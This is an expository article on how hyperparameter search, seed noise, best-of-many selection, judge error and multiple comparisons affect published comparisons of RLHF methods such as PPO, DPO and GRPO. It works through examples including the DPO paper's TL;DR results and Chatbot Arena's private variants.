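# Hyperparameter search, early stopping and the fair comparison of RLHF training methods

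## What is compared when two RLHF methods are compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Several algorithms can carry out its final stage, and a paper that introduces a new one usually reports that it beats an older one. The evidence is the scores of two trained models, one from each algorithm. Those scores depend on the algorithm, but also on which settings the researchers tried, how many times they tried them, and when they stopped training.

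### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF usually has three stages. First, researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers so that it replies to a request instead of continuing the text (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Second, they sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, people mark the better answer in each pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those marks. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Third, they train the SFT model further to produce answers with a high reward; the model being trained at this stage is called the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

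The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Under it, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P$ over the marked pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each pair, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Raw rewards from two different reward models are therefore not comparable.

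The last stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $r_\phi$ the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers like those of the SFT model, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further but risks over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

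### How the methods use the data

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, works on fresh samples. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A further network, the value function, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from there on. The advantage $A$ is how much better things went than that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, usually in several gradient steps on the same batch. To keep those steps from going too far, it clips the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new and old probability and maximises

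$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO's clipped objective stops increasing once the probability of a token with positive advantage has risen by 20%. PPO requires four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

The REINFORCE family does without the value function. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The others average 2, so the best answer has an advantage of 4. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation,

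$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

which gives the same answer (6 − 3)/1.87, or about 1.6. GRPO also takes over PPO's clipping. In both RLOO and GRPO every token of an answer receives the same advantage, and if all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt teach the policy nothing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

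$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two answers, and that difference is all Bradley–Terry needs. Substituting it into the reward model's loss produces a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

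Each DPO step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Among the variants, IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, while SimPO drops the reference model, averages the log-probability over the length of the answer and adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the preferred answer should win. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists twenty members of the family, including DPO. Most are offline methods, which train on a fixed set of preference pairs. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are online methods, which train on fresh samples from the current policy.

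Much of the recent evidence on these algorithms comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer instead of a learned reward model scoring it. RLVR studies are relevant here because they run the same algorithms with mostly the same settings. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), for instance, varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the group size. However, such a checker is much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model, so findings that depend on how easily the reward is over-optimised may not carry over between the two settings.

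### Runs, checkpoints and scores

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes and training does not learn, such as the learning rate, $\beta$ or the group size. A configuration is a full set of hyperparameters. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists one for GRPO (including a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, batches of 64 episodes, clipping at 0.2 and no KL penalty) and reports 81.2% for GRPO and 85.7% for PPO on a set of maths problems. The reward was based on whether the answer was right or wrong, so this is RLVR-type evidence. The two percentages don't show whether another configuration would have closed the gap, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) describes GRPO's stability and final performance as highly sensitive to such settings. GRPO and PPO also can't share an entire configuration, because GRPO has a group size, which PPO does not need,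 and PPO has a value function to train.

The random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A run is one training of one configuration with one seed. A run in a hyperparameter search is called a trial, and a method's tuning budget is the number of trials (or the total compute) allotted to its search. Two runs that differ only in their seed should end with different scores. Li later found that a data-loading bug had made such runs identical. After the fix, DPO's scores on a 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over two seeds.

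A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during a training run, and a team may publish one other than the last. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* quotes the makers of Starling, a 2023 chat model, as saying that they selected a checkpoint from one of their reinforcement learning runs.

Papers on hyperparameter search often use "early stopping" for two different practices. Early termination means abandoning a trial during a search because its partial results look weak. Early stopping means ending training before performance degrades, or keeping a checkpoint from before it did. Suppose a team starts sixteen configurations, drops the twelve with the lowest reward after 100 steps, trains the other four for 1,000 steps, and keeps the winner's best checkpoint, from step 600. Dropping the twelve was early termination, which saved compute but risked losing a configuration that starts slowly.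 Going back to step 600 was early stopping, which saved no compute but raised the score of a run the team had already decided to keep.

Three kinds of score are common. The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which the policy is trained to increase. The gold reward is a trusted score, often from a larger reward model, that stands in for human judgement and is not used to train the policy. Rafailov and colleagues had a gold reward in their experiment with film reviews, where a sentiment classifier defined what a good answer was. The judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the policy's answer to a baseline answer. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in the preference data itself. It also found that methods which optimise win rate directly fall short of their theoretical promise, and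 that difficulties in optimisation affect their results much more than the design choices that distinguish them.

### One published number, traced back

Rafailov and colleagues report a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. This result helped make DPO well known.

GPT-4 (the version of March 2023) compared each method's summaries with human-written ones, so the 61% and 57% don't come from a direct comparison of DPO and PPO. When the researchers did compare the two directly, the winner depended on the wording of the prompt given to GPT-4. Under a simple prompt about the important points of the post, GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time, so PPO won. Under a prompt that also asked for concision, it preferred DPO 54% of the time. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results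 because, under the first, GPT-4 liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people do. That is a good reason, and the human ratings support the result, but a team that used only the simple prompt and could not afford human raters would have reported that PPO won.

DPO ran on this task with $\beta = 0.5$ (the default elsewhere in the paper is 0.1), a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64. The researchers say they did not meaningfully tune $\beta$, so 61% may be less than DPO can do. They describe no search for PPO on this task, so it is unclear whether 57% is near the best PPO can do. They sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1, with higher temperatures making the sampling more random. Both headline figures come from temperature 0, where PPO did best. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untrained base model.

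The account of the experiment doesn't give the number of seeds, so a reader cannot tell how much of a 4-point gap another pair of runs would reproduce. It also gives no rule for choosing the checkpoint, which leaves it unclear whether the test prompts helped to pick the model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids this second problem. It selects hyperparameters and checkpoints for both DPO and PPO by win rate on held-out prompts, and keeps the scores of its test benchmark out of the selection.

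### Three meanings of "better"

"A beats B" can mean that A scores higher when researchers have tuned both methods as well as possible, that A is the better choice for a user who can run only a handful of trials, or that A scores higher at default settings. The following table uses invented numbers. Each method has a high score at some share of its possible settings and a lower score at all the others, including the defaults.

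| Method | Share of settings with the high score | Win rate at default | Average best of five random trials | Win rate when fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | **58** | 59.9 | 60 |
| B | 50% | 54 | **62.7** | 63 |
| C | 5% | 52 | 55.6 | **68** |

Five trials of method C all miss the good settings with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the expected best score of the five is 0.774 × 52 + 0.226 × 68 = 55.6. Each method scores highest in one column. An advocate of C could therefore show it ahead by tuning heavily, and an advocate of A could do the same by keeping the defaults, both with accurate numbers.

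Published papers make all of these claims, often without saying which one they are making. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) aims to measure tuned performance. It ran extensive sweeps of PPO and GRPO with learned rewards, and its main figure shows the runs with the highest reward gain and a smooth learning curve. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) is harder to classify. It lists five values of $\beta$ for PPO and six for GRPO, but runs PPO in only one of its experimental settings because PPO was sensitive to hyperparameters and uncompetitive in preliminary trials. Those trials give a user with a small budget a good reason to skip PPO, but they are weak evidence about how PPO performs at its best.

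Li gave every method the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and lists $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. On grade-school maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a GRPO variant reached 58.0%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, averaged over three seeds. The answers were checked for correctness, so the ranking may not hold for human preference. Sharing $\beta$ is a problem on any data, though, because it has a different effect in DPO's loss than in SimPO's. A pair of answers meets SimPO's margin only when the log-probability per token of the preferred answer exceeds the other's by $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's $\gamma = 0.5$ that ratio is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens must be about 150 times as probable on (geometric) average. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* searched the ranges that SimPO's inventors recommend and settled on $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, a ratio of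 0.8 and a factor of about 2.2. The shared setting can't fully explain SimPO's last place, since SimPO came first in Li's 7-billion-parameter runs, but the 38.7% measures SimPO only at that setting.

The dispute over DPO and PPO in late 2023 involved the same confusion. According to Interconnects, DPO worked at unusually low learning rates, around 5 × 10⁻⁷. A comparison by Nvidia that put PPO slightly ahead used 9 × 10⁻⁶, eighteen times as high. PPO may well have been better in that set-up, but the result doesn't rule out DPO winning with a well-tuned learning rate.

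For most users, the limited-budget case is the one that matters. Lambert quotes figures for Olmo 3 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter model, whose team tried four learning rates for the SFT stage alone, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours for one hyperparameter. Rafailov and colleagues made "almost no tuning" part of their case for DPO, which is an attractive claim about small budgets. The 61 and the 57 cannot settle that claim, because doing so would take scores for both methods after the same small number of trials.

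## How choosing the best of several noisy runs inflates a score

Suppose a team trains one configuration five times, changing only the random seed. The five runs have an average win rate of 60%, and the best one reaches 63%. If the team reports 63%, it overstates the result by about 3 points, because anyone who repeats the method should expect about 60%. This inflation grows with the number of runs the team chooses from and with how much scores vary by chance, so a method that gets more runs can have a higher best score without being better.

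### How much scores vary by chance

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building new training corpora to raise accuracy before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every difference they had interpreted from single runs was smaller than that range, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

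They describe the training variance as roughly twice as large as the sampling error of ±3.4 points from using 1,000 particular questions. They seem to be comparing the 7.7-point range with the 3.4. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the matching standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times as large. But that standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. These were also supervised fine-tuning runs. Reinforcement learning could well be noisier, because the policy generates its own training data and an early difference between two runs changes what they train on later. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 5 points for RLVR runs on one or a few GPUs. Li's DPO figure was 2 points, from only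 two seeds.

A finished model's score also varies each time it is run on the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) had nine finished models answer the same maths problems 20 times each, with a new sampling seed each time and no retraining. They give the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, though most of the values for AIME'24 in their main results are between about 2 and 8 points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The variation depends heavily on the test set. One 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24, and 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the 500 problems of MATH500.

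Even the 4.8 understates the uncertainty, because the 30 problems stayed the same. A model that solves a fraction $p$ of $n$ independently drawn problems has a score with standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 28.7% and 30 problems is 8.3 points. Repeating the same problems gives a smaller spread because the model solves some of them almost every time and others almost never. Another 30 problems would bring a different mix of easy and hard ones.

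Hardware and software add to this variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between them. Each score was an average over ten sampling seeds, and sampling noise alone would typically spread five such averages over 3 to 6 points, so hardware probably explains only part of the 8-point difference. Another model scored 22.2% under one evaluation framework and 17.7% under another. This evidence comes from RLVR, but it probably applies to RLHF too, since neither the arithmetic of small test sets nor the effect of hardware depends on where the reward came from.

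The problem is older than language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues (2018) on evaluations that other researchers can't reproduce, and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on how sensitive reinforcement learning algorithms are to their random seeds.

### Noise from the judge

RLHF papers usually report a judged win rate, and the same formula applies to it. With 200 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 points. The error of a gap between two methods is larger, because both scores are uncertain. If DPO and PPO had earned their 61% and 57% on the TL;DR task from 200 independent prompts each, the 4-point gap would have had a standard error of 4.9 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,200 prompts per method. (Using the same prompts for both methods usually helps, because an unusually easy prompt then raises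 both scores.)

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $q$, and its errors have nothing to do with which method wrote the answer. It then reports a win for the policy in two cases: the policy's answer is better and the judge is right, or the answer is worse and the judge is wrong. If the true win rate is $w$, the observed one is

$$w_{\text{obs}} = qw + (1-q)(1-w)$$

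If a judge is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 75% appears as 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. A judge with accuracy $q$ multiplies the distance from 50% by $2q-1$, here 0.4, so a true lead of 25 points appears as 10. The standard error hardly changes, so detecting the same true lead takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many prompts.

A team that knows $q$ from a sample of human-labelled pairs can solve the equation for $w$ and recover the 75%, but this doesn't restore the lost precision. With 200 prompts, the observed 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, and dividing by 0.4 raises this to 8.7 points for the corrected 75%.

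Using more test prompts reduces independent errors, but it doesn't remove a bias in the judge, and it makes the biased result look more certain. For example, a judge that prefers longer answers, as GPT-4 did under the simple TL;DR prompt, favours whichever method writes longer ones.

### The best of several equal runs

Take $k$ runs of equal quality whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score lies below $\mu + \sigma z$ only if all $k$ scores do, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best score. Averaging over that density gives

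$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For two runs the result is easy to check by hand. The better score is the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and two normal draws are $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ apart on average, so $c_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi} = 0.56$.

| Number of runs $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
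|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation $c_k$, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

If method A has 3 runs and method B has 27, and the two methods are equally good, B's best score will on average be 2.00 − 0.85 = 1.15 standard deviations higher than A's. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, that is a lead of 2.3 points. If $\sigma$ is 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, the lead is 5.1 points, which is more than the published gap between DPO and PPO on TL;DR. B also wins 90% of the time, because each of the 30 runs is equally likely to be the best and 27 of them are B's. The 90% figure doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

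Giving both methods the same number of runs removes this advantage only if they are equally noisy. Suppose both get ten runs and have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 2 points for one method and 5 for the other. The noisier method's best run will then be higher by 1.54 × 3, or 4.6 points, on average. An unstable algorithm can therefore look better than a stable one in a comparison of best runs, even though someone who runs it only once should expect no better score and faces a much larger risk of a bad one.

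Real scores are often not normally distributed. In the Greek experiment, two runs scored near 76 and the third did much worse, partly because it failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions. The best of the three was 2.6 points above their average, whereas the formula with $\sigma = 4.4$ predicts 3.7. When most of the noise comes from occasional bad runs, picking the best run mainly avoids a failure, but the reported score is still higher than the average over seeds.

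### How much of a selected score is real

In an actual hyperparameter search the runs are not equal, because some configurations are better than others. The highest score is then partly quality and partly luck. Suppose the true quality $\theta$ of the configurations has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and chance adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are normal, the expected true quality of a run with score $S$ is

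$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S-\mu)$$

The fraction is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls each score towards the average. The winner of a search usually has the largest correction, since it is usually the run furthest above the average. Here is what the formula gives for 27 trials with an average score of 60 and noise of 2 points:

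| Standard deviation of true quality $\tau$ | Expected best score | Expected true quality of that run | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 67.2 | 1.8 |

A team can estimate both variances from its own search. The variance of all the trial scores estimates $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and the variance across a few repeats of one configuration estimates $\sigma^2$. If the standard deviation is 5 points across trials and 2 points across repeats, the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ is 1 − 4/25, or 0.84, and the team should expect to keep 84% of the winner's lead over the average trial. This is only approximate when some configurations collapse, because the scores then have a long lower tail.

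Verma describes a search agent's checkpoint that lost most of its lead when it was tested on more questions. It scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions per set. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points, so the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints depended largely on which questions happened to be in the test.

Published gains can shrink in the same way when outsiders measure them again. The makers of OpenRS, three maths models trained with reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the models at 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they started from. FastCuRL was 7.6 points ahead of the same starting model on AIME'24 but 4.7 ahead on the newer AIME'25, while DeepScaleR was 8.3 points ahead on AIME'24 and 8.0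 on AIME'25. Selection is only one possible cause. Different evaluation settings could explain the OpenRS gap, and FastCuRL's drop of 2.9 points is about as large as its standard error. The evidence also covers only one published checkpoint per method, and all of it is RLVR, so it can't rank the methods for use with learned rewards.

The way to remove the inflation depends on whether the claim is about a model or a method. A lucky seed can produce a checkpoint that really is better, which benefits anyone who downloads it but not someone who trains a new model with the same method. Suppose the scores of 27 equally good configurations have a standard deviation of 2 points from the seed and 3 points from the choice of test questions, or 3.6 points combined. The winner will then score 7.2 points too high on average. Testing the winning checkpoint on new questions removes the 5.0 points that came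 from the old questions. The remaining 2.2 points came from the lucky seed, and only retraining can remove them. A team making a claim about the method should therefore freeze the winning configuration, train it again with fresh seeds, score every new run on held-out questions and report the average. The new seeds and questions had no influence on the choice of configuration, so they are as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

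This works only as long as the held-out scores are not used to select a configuration. If a team dislikes the result and goes back to its second-best configuration, it is now using the held-out test for selection.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators score the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants there in private and publish only one. In early 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

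To measure the effect of luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the formula for the best of $k$ predicts an average gain of about 6 points from submitting two identical copies and about 21 points from submitting 27. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

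How much private testing helps is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Under the normal formula, those gains would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, far more than the 11 points of measurement noise, so the variants would need to have large real differences. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. A separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the plot came from drawing normal random numbers, so the chosen variance determined the result. It reports that a simulation of 50 identical submissions produced negligible differences, an order of magnitude below the claim. The two sides may be assuming different numbers of votes, since quadrupling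 the votes halves both the noise and the gain from luck. The current text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation that does fit Bradley–Terry scores to sampled battles.

The operators also say that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, and The Decoder reports that results from internal tests don't enter the rankings. This answers the charge of inflation well if the public score is based on votes cast after the company chose its model, because those votes act as a held-out test. Willison was unconvinced, arguing on his weblog that companies can still submit dozens of variants, keep the best and leave the other scores unpublished, which rewards them for gaming the leaderboard. Fresh votes don't resolve that objection, because the best of 27 variants may be the one that most suits the Arena's voters, and that real advantage on the leaderboard may be worth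 little elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. With a standard deviation of 11 points, that limit would reduce the expected gain due to luck from about 21 points to 9.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Averaging over fresh seeds gives an unbiased score, but the average of a few runs is still noisy. With $n$ runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the usual 5% level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability, $\Delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Solving for $n$ gives

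$$n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad z_1 = 1.96,\quad z_2 = 0.84$$

The number of runs grows with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the difference:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method for a 5-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.6 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top row is Verma's, who concludes that most small gains reported for reinforcement learning have too few seeds behind them. The bottom row looks like a way out, since 0.6 is about an eighth of 5 and the required number of runs falls by a factor of almost 70. (In practice one would want three runs and not two, because two runs say too little about their own spread.)

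Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.6 on MATH500 by asking one finished model the same questions repeatedly. Putting 0.6 into the formula therefore gives the number of times to test two existing checkpoints. Calculating how many times to train each method requires the spread between independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting repeated tests of one model for this spread, and also rules out using the variation between checkpoints within one run. A seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.6 is possible for a stable method on a large test set, but a team has to measure it.

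Measuring it also takes many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with 90% power, which raises $z_2$ to 1.28, and found that they needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points. They estimated the standard deviation from three runs, and its interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The lower end would require 3 seeds per arm, and the upper end about 400.

Reducing the noise is often cheaper than training more models. The spread of single-test scores combines the noise of training with the noise of testing, and a team can reduce the testing part by sampling answers $m$ times and averaging:

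$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{m}$$

If training noise is 2 points and testing noise is 4.8 points, the AIME'24 figure from above, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 106 runs per method with one test per run, and about 25 with ten. Further tests help less and less, because training noise alone would require 16 runs even if testing were perfect.

Making training less noisy also reduces the number of seeds needed. In one of Verma's experiments, runs with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the uncompressed runs, which cut the number needed from 56 to about 7. However, the compression may reduce quality. Verma had earlier claimed from a single seed that it did not, but withdrew the claim after applying this calculation to it.

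The same formula applies to RLHF with learned rewards, but none of these values of $\sigma$ can be assumed to hold there. The seed might affect how early a run begins to over-optimise. If so, runs would drift further apart the longer they train.

### When a paper makes many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive about one time in twenty when there is no real difference. Suppose a team compares DPO with the nineteen other members of the family that Li lists, and none of them is better or worse than DPO. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The actual chance is somewhat lower because all nineteen comparisons share the same DPO runs, but a team that reported only the winner would still probably be reporting a chance result.

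The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Each of the nineteen then has to reach $p < 0.0026$, which raises $z_1$ from 1.96 to about 3.01. For a 2-point gain with a standard deviation of 5 points, the number of runs needed per method rises from 99 to about 185. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and loses less power. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/19, the next against 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first failure. A team only looking for candidates to retest could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among its findings.

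All of these corrections depend on counting every comparison that was tried. Trying three judge prompts on each of four benchmarks makes twelve comparisons, even if only one is reported. Verma compared four ways of stabilising the training of a large model and found that COMBO led on validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on the highest training reward within 100 steps, though its run had not finished all 100. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing such results can choose the winner, so Verma recommends fixing the measure and the budget before the first run. Ranking runs by the proxy reward also risks selecting those that over-optimise it.

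A large enough effect can be detected despite the noise between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy difference that remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 62 comparisons, a 6.9-point effect of adding a second phase of training (p = 0.0008). They estimated it from 15 independently trained models and checked it with a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels of the runs and counts how often chance produces a gap at least as large. The effect is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between two seeds of a single configuration, and they could detect it only because they averaged over many runs.

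## Which hyperparameters are searched, and over what range

A hyperparameter search can only find settings that the researchers include in it. If a method's best learning rate lies outside the range they try, or if they never vary the setting that limits the method's performance, more trials won't help.

Comparisons of RLHF methods mostly follow one of three designs. In a default-baseline comparison, researchers tune the method they favour and run its rival at standard settings. In an identical-settings comparison, they give every method the same hyperparameter values. In a separate-search comparison, they search for the best values for each method separately.

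The choice can decide the result. Suppose the win rates of methods A and B depend only on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$S_A = 64 - 8\,(\log_{10}\eta + 6)^2, \qquad S_B = 66 - 8\,(\log_{10}\eta + 7)^2$$

Method A peaks at 64% with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and method B peaks at 66% with 10⁻⁷, so B is 2 points better at its best. Either method scores 8 points lower when its learning rate is ten times higher or lower than its best value.

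| Design | A's score | B's score | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B tuned, A at a default of 10⁻⁵ | 56 | 66 | B ahead by 10 |
| Both at 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 58 | A ahead by 6 |
| Separate searches over 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 66 | B ahead by 2 |
| Separate searches over 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 58 | A ahead by 6 |

Method A does better at any shared learning rate above about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and method B does better at any lower one, so the choice of shared learning rate determines which method wins. Tuning each method separately has the same problem when the search range excludes one method's best learning rate.

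The two designs that require less tuning are still useful. A default baseline shows what someone who never tunes the old method would gain by switching to a tuned new one, and identical settings leave researchers little room to favour a method. But neither design measures how good the methods are when tuned. Published comparisons of PPO and DPO include examples close to all three designs, and their results conflict.

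### PPO with better settings

Two comparisons from 2024 gave different impressions of PPO. According to *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that simpler algorithms such as REINFORCE and RLOO could outperform PPO, while Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on several benchmarks. Spangher and colleagues consider the hyperparameter exploration in both studies limited.

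In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led on academic benchmarks when successful products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. They identified three changes that improved PPO. The first, advantage normalisation, subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the advantages no longer depends on the scale of the reward. The second is a larger batch (512 answers by default, against 64 in their baseline), which averages each update over more answers and cuts its sampling noise to about a third. The third replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, so the reference slowly follows the policy.

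They added the changes one after another:

| Model | Dialogue reward | Introductory problems solved | Interview problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
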